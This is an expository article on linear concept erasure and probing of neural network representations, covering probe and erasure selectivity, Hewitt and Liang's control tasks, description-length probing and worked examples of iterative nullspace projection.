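# Linear concept erasure and the selectivity of probes in neural networks

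## Probes, directions and what it means to erase a concept

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods that edit a neural network's internal activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept from them. The concept may be grammatical, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or social, such as the gender of the person a text describes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether the concept can be predicted from them. Probing and erasure share most of their mathematics, since the simplest way to erase a concept is to train a probe for it and then delete the part of the activations that the probe uses.

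Researchers judge both probes and erasures by their "selectivity", but the word means something different in each case. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, where the labels are random and only memorising helps. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the word for whether an edit had removed the target concept and nothing else, and added a footnote telling readers not to confuse the two meanings. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), which also studies edits, repeats the warning in a footnote. The terms *probe selectivity* and *erasure selectivity* distinguish the two quantities. Neither can be inferred from the other, because probe selectivity compares two sets of labels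 on the same unedited activations, while erasure selectivity compares the activations before and after an edit.

Erasure selectivity doesn't mean much without completeness, and the reverse is also true. Completeness is how thoroughly an edit removes or changes the target concept. As Canby and colleagues point out, an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness. Multiplying every activation by zero gives high completeness but low selectivity.

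### Activations as points, probes as lines

A network such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every word, called the word's representation. In the smaller standard version of BERT, the list has 768 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Two dimensions are enough to picture almost everything that follows, with each word as a dot on a sheet of paper.

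A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold. A probe for grammatical number multiplies each coordinate of the representation h by the matching weight and adds the products to get a score, written w·h. It predicts "plural" if the score exceeds the threshold and "singular" otherwise. With w = (3, 4) and a threshold of zero, the point (2, 1) scores 3×2 + 4×1 = 10 and is classified as plural, while (−2, 1) scores −2 and is classified as singular. The points that score zero form a straight line through the origin, perpendicular to w. Moving a point parallel to this line does not change its score.

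With more than two classes, a probe has one weight vector per class, stacked as the rows of a matrix W, and predicts the class with the highest score. Hewitt and Liang use such a probe with 45 classes, one for each part-of-speech tag. Training adjusts only the probe, not the network. Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network whose boundary can be curved, because a network might store a concept in a form that no straight boundary can separate.

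### Why a concept looks like a direction

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an early finding about word vectors as a likely reason for the popularity of linear accounts. The vector from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the vector from "woman" to "man". If the same vector separates every such pair, then gender is a direction in the space, and a word's position along it gives the word's gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. Its strong form holds that every concept a network uses has its own direction, while its weak form holds this only for some concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the strong form as a sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a concept's direction and each α is the strength of that concept in the input.

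The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept is a single direction, has known counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes up a plane. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that this is still compatible with linearity if a concept can occupy a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin) instead of a single direction. The distinction matters for erasure because deleting one direction in the plane collapses the circle to a line segment, along which Monday and Thursday may still be far apart.

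Even if a representation is a sum of concept directions, a probe may not be able to recover each concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the first property, linear representation, from the second, linear accessibility. When a network represents more concepts than its space has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so a probe for one concept picks up interference from the others.

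### Flattening the sheet

Erasure by projection starts from the nullspace, the set of vectors that a matrix maps to zero. For a probe with weights (3, 4), the nullspace is the line through the origin and (4, −3), because 3×4 − 4×3 = 0. If the probe's threshold is zero, this line is also its decision boundary. In a 768-dimensional space, the nullspace of a single weight vector has 767 dimensions.

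Now push every dot on the sheet onto that line. Every dot then scores zero, and the probe gives the same answer for all of them. A projection is a flattening of this kind, and it can move the dots at different angles:

- An orthogonal projection moves each dot at right angles to the line, which is the shortest way there. The formula is h − (w·h / w·w) w. The dot at (2, 1) moves 2 units and lands at (0.8, −0.6).
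- An oblique projection moves each dot along some other chosen arrow v until it meets the same line. The formula becomes h − (w·h / w·v) v. If v points straight up the page, the dot at (2, 1) moves 2.5 units and lands at (2, −1.5).

The oblique projection makes a larger change, but it leaves the horizontal coordinate unchanged. If that coordinate encoded another concept worth keeping, the larger change would do less harm, so the smallest edit is not necessarily the most selective.

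Either way the sheet loses a dimension. The rank of a linear map is the number of dimensions its output fills. On the sheet, a rotation has rank 2, a projection onto a line has rank 1, and a map that sends every dot to the origin has rank 0. Erasure has to lower the rank. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Null It Out* that a linear map of full rank is invertible and so cannot hide anything, since a new classifier can build the inverse into its weights.

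Whether a concept appears to be erased depends on which probe is used to check. A frozen probe, trained before the edit, necessarily fails because the edit removes the direction it relies on. A refitted probe, trained on the edited representations, may still succeed, because several directions in a high-dimensional space can each carry part of the same concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, therefore repeatedly trains a new probe and projects out its direction.

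### Covariance, whitening and the two arrows of a concept

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, over the data, of the product of their deviations from their means. If two coordinates have positive covariance, a plot of one against the other tends to slope up to the right. The covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates, and the cross-covariance contains the covariance of each coordinate with the concept's label. For a concept with two values, the cross-covariance is a vector parallel to the line between the two groups' means, and it is zero exactly when those means are equal.

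"The direction of a concept" can mean the direction between the class centres or the weights of the best linear probe, and these can differ when coordinates are correlated within each class. Suppose singular and plural words form two clouds of the same shape, with the plural centre one unit to the right of the singular centre. Within each cloud, let the horizontal variance be 2, the vertical variance 1 and the covariance 1. The arrow between the centres points along (1, 0), but the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, −1). Subtracting the vertical coordinate cancels noise that the two coordinates share, which reduces the variance within each cloud from 2 to 1 and leaves the gap between the centres unchanged.

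Yao and colleagues argue that these arrows are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If the horizontal unit of measurement is halved, every horizontal coordinate doubles. The arrow between the centres becomes (2, 0), while the probe's weights must become (0.5, −1) to keep every score unchanged. The angle between the two goes from 45 to about 63 degrees, although no information has been added or lost. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) makes the same point about invertible changes of coordinates in general, which preserve all linear scores but alter angles. An orthogonal projection relies on a right angle, so what it removes depends partly on the units.

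Whitening uses the data to set the units. It stretches and squeezes the data until the variance is 1 in every direction and the coordinates have no covariance. In whitened coordinates, the line between the two class means is parallel to the weight vector of the best least-squares probe, so one orthogonal projection removes both directions. Undoing the whitening generally turns this into an oblique projection in the original coordinates, which moves each point parallel to the line between the class means until every point has the same probe score. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) works roughly this way.

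### Readable is not the same as used

Suppose the next layer of a network responds only to the horizontal coordinate of the sheet, and grammatical number lies entirely along the vertical one. A probe could then read number without error, yet deleting number would change nothing the network does afterwards. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to the fact that researchers train the probe separately, on the representations of a network already trained for its own task. The probe's accuracy is evidence about what those representations contain, but it does not establish whether the network uses that information. For example, Barez and colleagues mention that a representation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

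Failure to read a concept is weak evidence too. The concept may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

This distinction separates the two reasons researchers erase concepts. One is protection. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues say that hiring and loan decisions should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. They insert an erasing projection just before the last layer of a trained network, then retrain only that layer on the edited representations. In this setting, a concept that is still readable is already a concern, because the retrained layer might learn to use it.

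The other purpose of erasure is to test what a model relies on. Elazar and colleagues reason that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at it. For example, one can delete part of speech from BERT's representations, pass the edited versions to the word-prediction layer, and see whether the predictions get worse. Because nobody retrains the model in this test, Canby and colleagues object to judging such edits by what a retrained model could recover. Collateral damage is the greater danger. If the edit also removed a word's position in the sentence, that alone might make the predictions worse, and the experimenter would wrongly blame part of speech. Poor erasure selectivity can therefore make the conclusion of a reliance test false, whereas in the hiring case it reduces accuracy.

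### Linear guardedness

The usual standard of success is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than one that ignores the representation. *Null It Out* measures this by accuracy. If 70 per cent of the people in a dataset are women, no linear classifier may guess gender correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a representation can meet this standard on the whole dataset but fail it on a subset. For example, a classifier may predict gender no better than chance across all professions but better than chance among nurses.

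*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) instead uses a predictor that outputs a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Each version can count a concept as erased when the other does not. For example, if a concept applies to 5 per cent of the inputs on the left half of the sheet and 15 per cent on the right, "no" is the best guess everywhere, so no predictor can be more accurate than one that ignores the representation. But a predictor that reports 5 and 15 per cent has a lower loss than one that always reports 10.

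An example adapted from the same paper shows the reverse case. Four equal, tight clusters sit in the four quadrants of the sheet, with the concept present in the upper right and lower left and absent in the other two. The two groups have the same centre, so no linear predictor of probabilities can do better than always predicting fifty-fifty. Yet a line that cuts off the upper-right cluster classifies three of the four clusters correctly. A claim of guardedness is therefore incomplete without a specified loss.

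The four clusters are linearly guarded, but the sign of the product of the two coordinates still gives the concept without error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states the general rule that linear guardedness does not make a representation independent of the concept, so an MLP may still recover it. The paper also notes that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on guarded data gives every input the same score. Chance performance by such a probe on the data used to fit the erasure therefore shows only that the algebra holds.

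## Measuring a probe's selectivity with control tasks

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the representation. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation is lossless, meaning that the network's input can be reconstructed from it exactly, a flexible enough probe could learn any task from it, given enough examples. Such a probe could recover the words and learn the grammar itself, as a classifier trained on raw text would. Its accuracy would be high even if the network had done no grammatical analysis.

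A probe can easily predict parts of speech well by memorising the answer for each word. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word "table" and has stored "noun" for it will usually be right. This would work even if the representation contained nothing that nouns have in common.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang measure how well a probe can memorise by giving it a second task that requires nothing else. The construction relies on the difference between a word type, which is a distinct word, and a token, which is one occurrence of it. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types. For part-of-speech tagging, the steps are:

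1. Keep the sentences, the representations and the 45 possible tags of the real task.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word type. The draw follows the frequencies of the real tags, so common tags stay common.
3. Give that tag to every token of the type, whatever the context. If "run" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in both "a long run" and "they run".
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and measure its accuracy on held-out text.

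The probe has to identify each word and store its control tag separately, because knowing that a word is a verb does not help predict the tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, in percentage points.

A probe that has memorised the control tag of every word in the training set can still only guess the tags of other words. The ceiling on control accuracy is therefore the fraction of test tokens whose types occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 97 per cent of test tokens have types that occur in training and guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 97.3 per cent.

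In dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb a subject belongs to. This task needs a different kind of random rule because the possible answers are positions in the sentence, and their number changes with the sentence's length. Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type one of three rules: always attach the word to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last.

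### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using the first of its two layers that take context into account. The labels and about 40,000 training sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-made grammatical annotation. The table gives part-of-speech results for a linear probe and for an MLP with one hidden layer of, by default, 1,000 units. Each cell shows real accuracy minus control accuracy.

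| Probe | Default settings | Dropout of 0.4 | Rank or hidden size of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 97.1 − 67.3 = 29.8 | 97.0 − 64.0 = 33.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.5 − 93.4 = 4.1 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

With default settings, the accuracies of the linear and MLP probes differ by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The MLP can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech than the linear probe's similar score. The linear probe also memorises a lot, since it gets 71.2 per cent of the random tags right.

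The 26.0 points do not measure how much of the accuracy comes from the representation, because a probe that can memorise may not do so on the real task, where a simpler rule may be available. On dependency edges, for example, the MLP scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control task, so its probe selectivity was −0.7. The representation cannot have contributed a negative amount; the control task was easier for that probe than the real one.

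The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But it often labelled names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP picks up "plural" and "proper noun" as separate cues and combines them into a tag. If so, the probe is doing the combining, and the error gives a false impression of what ELMo represents.

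### Limiting what a probe can memorise

Making the probe much smaller was the most effective change for part-of-speech tagging. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. The information used to choose a tag then has to pass through ten numbers, which is enough for a rule that treats similar words alike but leaves less room to memorize thousands of unrelated word-tag pairs.

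Training on only 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised probe selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the control task. For dependency edges, the same restriction badly reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better there, raising the MLP's probe selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, although real accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5 per cent. The strength of the penalty had to be tuned, because only some values gave both high accuracy and high selectivity.

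Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It helped the linear probe a little, but it did not reliably make MLPs selective. Hewitt and Liang observe that reducing the gap between training and test accuracy, the usual aim of such methods, is not enough to ensure selectivity. This may be because the control task gives a word like "run" the same tag in the training and test sentences, so memorising words does not create a gap that dropout could reduce. Stopping training early also had little effect on part-of-speech probes, perhaps for the same reason.

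A less selective probe is sometimes the better choice. After Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers found 92.8 per cent of dependency edges, against 91.0 for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. They conclude that a bilinear function misses some of the syntactic information in ELMo. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation holds. They replace the control task with a control function, which alters the representation and leaves the labels unchanged. The score is how much information about the property this removes. Belinkov adds that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

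### Counting bits instead of errors

Choosing a probe's hidden size by hand only indirectly measures how difficult it is to predict the labels from the representations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this directly, as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. Fewer bits mean a simpler relationship between the representations and the labels.

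In their set-up, Alice has the representations and the labels, while Bob has only the representations. If both had the same trained probe, Alice could send a label at a cost of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a label with probability 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. Without a probe, each of the 45 tags costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. The total for n labels is

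L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a representation and yᵢ its label. This is the same quantity that a probe normally minimises in training.

Bob does not have the trained probe, however, so the full cost must cover the probe too. A probe that has memorised a long list of words makes the labels cheap, but it takes many bits to describe. Voita and Titov use two ways of counting this cost:

- In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Each weight is a range of plausible values instead of an exact number, described by a distribution β. The cost is KL(β‖α) plus the expected cost of the labels, where KL measures how far β departs from a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Weights that need little precision are cheap to send, and training removes units that are not worth their cost.
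- In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels at 5.5 bits each, and both of them train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses this probe to encode the next portion, then both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end of the data. The total is small if the probe learns the task from a few examples.

Hewitt and Liang's small hidden layers and small training sets were rough versions of these two measures. Voita and Titov reused their data and their MLP, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On the same ELMo layer, accuracy was 97.5 per cent on the real task and 91.9 per cent on the control task. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags (roughly 0.09 bits per word) and 470 kilobits for the control tags (roughly 0.5 bits per word). The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the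 control tags. Pruning left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers of the real-task probe, and 272 and 260 in those of the control probe.

The difference matters most on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. There the MLP scored 93.7 per cent on the real task and 96.3 on the control task, so probe selectivity was negative. Yet the variational code was much shorter for the real task, at 163 kilobits against 267. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of them, but the control code was longer for all ten. Code length ranged only from 159 to 163 kilobits for the real tags, but from 254 to 336 for the control tags. The ranking of the two tasks by code length is therefore stable, but the size of the gap depends on the probe.

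Belinkov notes that description length, like accuracy, depends on the probe, the network and the datasets. The two codes can also rank models differently. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the lowest layer. One task was coreference, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random copy (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained model (55 against 65).

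### One random label per word or per example

Many later studies report a "random-label control" that shuffles the labels across individual examples, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control task draws one random label per word type. Suppose "bank" occurs a hundred times in the training text and ten times in the test text. In Hewitt and Liang's version, all 110 occurrences have the same random tag, so a probe that learns it in training gets the ten test cases right. If the labels are shuffled, the training occurrences have a mixture of tags unrelated to those in the test text, so the probe does no better than chance on the test cases, however much it memorises.

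A control with shuffled labels therefore scores about chance with any probe, and subtracting its score gives the probe's accuracy above chance. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained an MLP on the representations of two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. Its accuracy was between 81 and 87 per cent for six language models. The control accuracies, averaged over ten shuffles, were between 49 and 52 per cent. The reported selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 therefore add little information to the accuracies. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports the same pattern in a task with three classes, where probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.332 across 13 models.

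Shuffling is still useful as a check on the experiment. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that if a procedure does better than it should on random labels, information has usually leaked between the training and test data. But shuffling does not measure a probe's capacity to memorise, and selectivity computed from shuffled labels is not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's figures.

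Labels drawn per word type are also less useful as a control if no word type occurs in both the training and the test data, because memorising them does not help on the test. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used splits with and without this overlap on Pythia, a family of open language models. In their grammatical and semantic tasks, the training and test sets shared word types, so a control probe could score well by memorising. In other tasks, the probe had to predict statistics such as the frequency of a word or short sequence of words. For these, they put each word or sequence in only one of the two sets, so memorising did not help on the test set.

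Testing a probe only on words absent from its training data can replace the control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this with a probe for the number of times a character occurs in a word. A probe that had memorised an answer for each training word could not use those answers on the new words. It could still exploit a cue that new words share with the training words, such as length, so the split does not rule out every shortcut.

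Researchers still use the original control task when words recur in the data. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied it to LLaMA-3-8B's activations after a sparse autoencoder had converted them into a much longer list of features, most of them zero. They conclude that memorising words does not explain how well their probes recover parts of speech.

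### Controls for position

The original control tasks suit properties of words, and Belinkov remarks that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Current studies of language models often probe for something that is not a property of a word, such as whether the model is about to answer correctly. Memorising words may not be the relevant risk in these studies, which need controls for whatever shortcuts a probe could learn from their own data.

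The linear probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) could do well by using only a token's position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two models write out their reasoning on questions from 25 tasks and saved the representation at each token. They then copied each representation into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the representation "recovering" if that answer was correct and "failed" otherwise, and trained the probe to predict the label, testing it on new questions. Position helps predict the label because representations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones.

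They built two controls against this:

- The origin control gives one random label to each position and keeps it for every question. It is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of word types, and a probe can solve it only by identifying the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among representations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the link between the label and the particular question is gone. A probe can do better than chance only by predicting the success rate of each position.

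The scores below are AUROC values averaged over the 25 tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering representation above a randomly chosen failed one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Probe selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
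| Probe selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position result is good evidence that the probes do more than track position. Success rates by position give a score only slightly above chance, and the real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of task and model. The weakest case was a causal judgement task on Qwen, where the probe scored 0.524 and its selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position control and −0.021 against the origin control.

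Position fully determines the label in the origin control, so a probe that identified positions perfectly could score 1. In the within-position control, the same probe could use only the success rate for each position and would score less. The two probe selectivities are therefore on different scales, and the larger numbers in the last row do not mean that the within-position control is easier to pass. Neither control keeps each question's success rate fixed, so the probe may still be detecting easy questions.

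### Controls for surface features

Another common shortcut is the wording of the input. If the two classes of prompts contain different words, a probe can separate them without any help from the network's later processing. The usual control is a classifier that sees only the text, often as word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about information inside the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common class and a classifier trained on the prompt.

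A word-count baseline can be a far stricter test than shuffled labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes had to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed. The best probe was right 63.6 per cent of the time, which was 53 points better than training on shuffled labels (10.6 per cent) but only nine points better than a classifier on weighted word counts (54.6 per cent). *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found an even wider gap between the two baselines on its test set. Word counts alone separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, while permuted labels gave 0.515. Any probe direction that correlates with the format or source of those prompts would therefore score well.

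When a text classifier scores high, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the network represents the concept, though the network may still represent it. People express emotions in words, for example, so a text classifier should be able to detect them whether or not the network represents them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore reports several controls side by side. Shuffled labels test whether the labels are related to the representations at all, and a classifier on short strings of characters tests how well the text alone predicts the labels. A third control randomly compresses each representation to 64 numbers to test how much of the information survives.

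Braun's study concerns contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included the questions of a benchmark. The idea is to train a probe to separate suspect questions from questions that the model cannot have seen. The competing classifier uses a particularly broad set of surface features: the average of the input word vectors, character strings, counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an independent model assigns to the text. On WikiMIA, a dataset whose two halves come from different periods, this classifier was about 86 per cent accurate, so no probe result on that dataset could be clear evidence of memorised questions. On two better-matched splits of the Pile, a large training corpus, the classifier performed at chance.

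Braun requires further checks, each for a different error. Matching the two sets by length removes length as a cue. Projecting the representations onto random directions tests whether a result comes only from their large number of dimensions. The whole procedure should find no effect when run on two random halves of the unseen questions, so an effect there would suggest a fault in the method.

Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's was still unreliable. In simulations with no contamination, Braun increased the number of surface features from 96 to 1,200. The surface classifier's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 because a few hundred examples were too few to fit so many features. This made the probe seem better by comparison, and the false alarm rate rose from 3 to 99 per cent. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this particular problem because the real and control probes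 receive the same representations. Braun's solution is to compare the probe's accuracy across layers, using weights that add up to zero so that the surface classifier's score cancels out.

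## Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases a concept by repeatedly training a linear probe to predict it and projecting the probe's direction out of the representations. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, combining elements of two older approaches: deleting hand-picked directions and adversarial training.

### Hand-picked directions and adversaries

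Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word vectors trained on Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer". To reduce such stereotypes, they took the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he", found the main direction among them, and removed it from words that are gender-neutral by definition, such as "nurse". They kept the gender component in words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".

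In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested this method and one other, and concluded that both mostly hid the bias rather than removing it. The distances between the "neutralised" words still reflected gender well enough to recover it.

Adversarial training finds the concept from data instead. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the concept from the main network's representations, while the main network learns to do its own task and make the adversary fail. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) notes that these opposed goals often make training unstable. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) warns that the adversary's score during training cannot be trusted as evidence that the concept is gone, so a separately trained attacker has to check the result.

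Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), some of whom had helped invent INLP, report an extreme case in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. They trained BERT to predict people's professions from their biographies while training an adversary to predict their gender. The adversary's accuracy ended up close to chance, yet a newly trained classifier recovered gender with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

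Like adversarial training, INLP uses labelled data to learn which directions to remove, but it removes them with a fixed projection matrix and doesn't retrain the network. It doesn't need a main task, so it also works on pretrained word vectors.

### The algorithm

INLP starts with the representations, their concept labels and a matrix P that initially changes nothing (the identity matrix, I). Each round has four steps:

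1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the current representations.
2. Compute the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of its weights. For a concept with two values and a weight vector w, this is Pᵢ = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), the matrix form of the formula h − (w·h / w·w) w.
3. Apply Pᵢ to the representations, and replace P with PᵢP.
4. Return to step 1, unless the latest classifier did no better than always guessing the most common class or the planned number of rounds is over.

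The result is a single matrix P, so erasing the concept from a new representation h takes one multiplication, Ph. Each round removes the space that the classifier's weight vectors span, which is one dimension for a two-valued concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the weight vectors from different rounds are orthogonal. If the second linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent, each training step adds some multiple of a training vector to the weights. After the first round, every training vector lies in the nullspace of w₁, so any sum of their multiples does too. The trained w₂ is such a sum, so w₁·w₂ = 0.

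The matrix Rᵢ = wᵢwᵢᵀ/(wᵢᵀwᵢ) gives the part that round i removes. Because the weight vectors are at right angles, R₁R₂ = 0 and the combined edit P₂P₁ equals I − R₁ − R₂. The order of the rounds doesn't change this matrix, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Products of projections do not usually have these properties. For example, if the sheet is projected onto the horizontal axis and then onto a 45-degree line, each repeat of the pair halves the points' distance from the origin.

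Rounding errors build up when a computer multiplies many projection matrices. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore store each Rᵢ, add them together and compute the nullspace of the sum. For any vector h, hᵀ(R₁ + … + Rₙ)h is the sum of the squared lengths of h's components along the weight vectors. It is zero only if h is perpendicular to all of them, so the nullspace of the sum is exactly the space that the rounds are meant to leave. They recompute P this way in every round and apply it to the original data. P is a valid projection even when the proof's conditions fail, for instance because the weights did not start at zero.

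Each round of orthogonal projection limits how much the distance between two points can shrink. If the classifier's weight vector w has length 1, the distance between x and x′ shrinks by no more than the difference between their scores, |w·x − w·x′|. For example, if a gender classifier gives two words the same score, the distance between them doesn't change. Each round removes only the direction the classifier uses, but that direction may also carry information unrelated to the concept.

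### Two rounds on two clouds

Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions in the plane, centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5.

The vertical coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it cannot separate them on its own. A classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate is right 84 per cent of the time. The best linear classifier again cancels shared noise by subtracting half the vertical coordinate, which gives w = (1, −0.5). The class centres still score 1 and −1, but the variance of the score within each class falls from 1 to 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. Accuracy is therefore Φ(1/√0.75) = Φ(1.155), or about 88 per cent, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

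The first round of INLP projects out w. This moves the centre at (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4) and the other to (−0.2, −0.4), and every point lands on the line through the origin and (1, 2). The centres are now 0.89 apart instead of 2, so the projection has weakened the concept but not removed it. Each centre is 0.45 from the midpoint, and the standard deviation along the line is 1.18, so a new classifier has an accuracy of Φ(0.45/1.18) = Φ(0.378), about 65 per cent.

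That is well above chance, so INLP needs a second round. The only direction left is (1, 2), which is at right angles to the first, as the proof requires. Projecting it out sends every point to the origin, which removes the concept along with all the other information in the points.

Deleting only the horizontal coordinate would have been enough, because both classes have the same bell curve along the vertical axis. No classifier could then have told them apart, and one dimension would have remained.

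INLP misses this solution because it removes the direction that classifies best, which differs from the direction whose removal hides the concept. The classes differ in their centres, which are separated horizontally. The classifier's direction w is about 27 degrees from horizontal, so projecting it out removes only the part of the gap between the centres that lies along w. The projection also does unnecessary damage by reducing the distance between (0, 1) and (0, −1), which differ only vertically, from 2 to 1.79.

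Ravfogel and colleagues described orthogonal projection as the least harmful way to remove the information a classifier uses, because it changes distances the least. This is true for a given classifier, but the classifier's direction may not be the right one to remove.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves this for classifiers fitted by least squares. If X contains the centred representations and y the labels, the best predictor has weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the direction to delete is the cross-covariance Xᵀy. In the example, these are proportional to (1, −0.5) and (1, 0). The one-step methods that followed INLP are based on this difference.

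Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, give a related explanation for support vector machines (SVMs), the classifiers in most of the original INLP experiments. An SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. If the classes are separable, only points on their outer edges determine that boundary. Projecting out the SVM's direction makes perfect classification impossible, but if most points lie away from the edges, a new classifier may still be fairly accurate.

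### Choices that change the result

INLP leaves several decisions to the user, and the example shows how much they can matter. Many classifiers include a penalty on large weights. With least squares and a penalty of λ times the squared length of w, the first direction becomes (1 + λ, −0.5), which turns towards the horizontal as λ grows. The second classifier's accuracy depends on the penalty:

| Penalty λ | First direction | First classifier | Second classifier |
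|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.5) | 88% | 65% |
| 1 | (1, −0.25) | 87% | 59% |
| 9 | (1, −0.05) | 85% | 52% |

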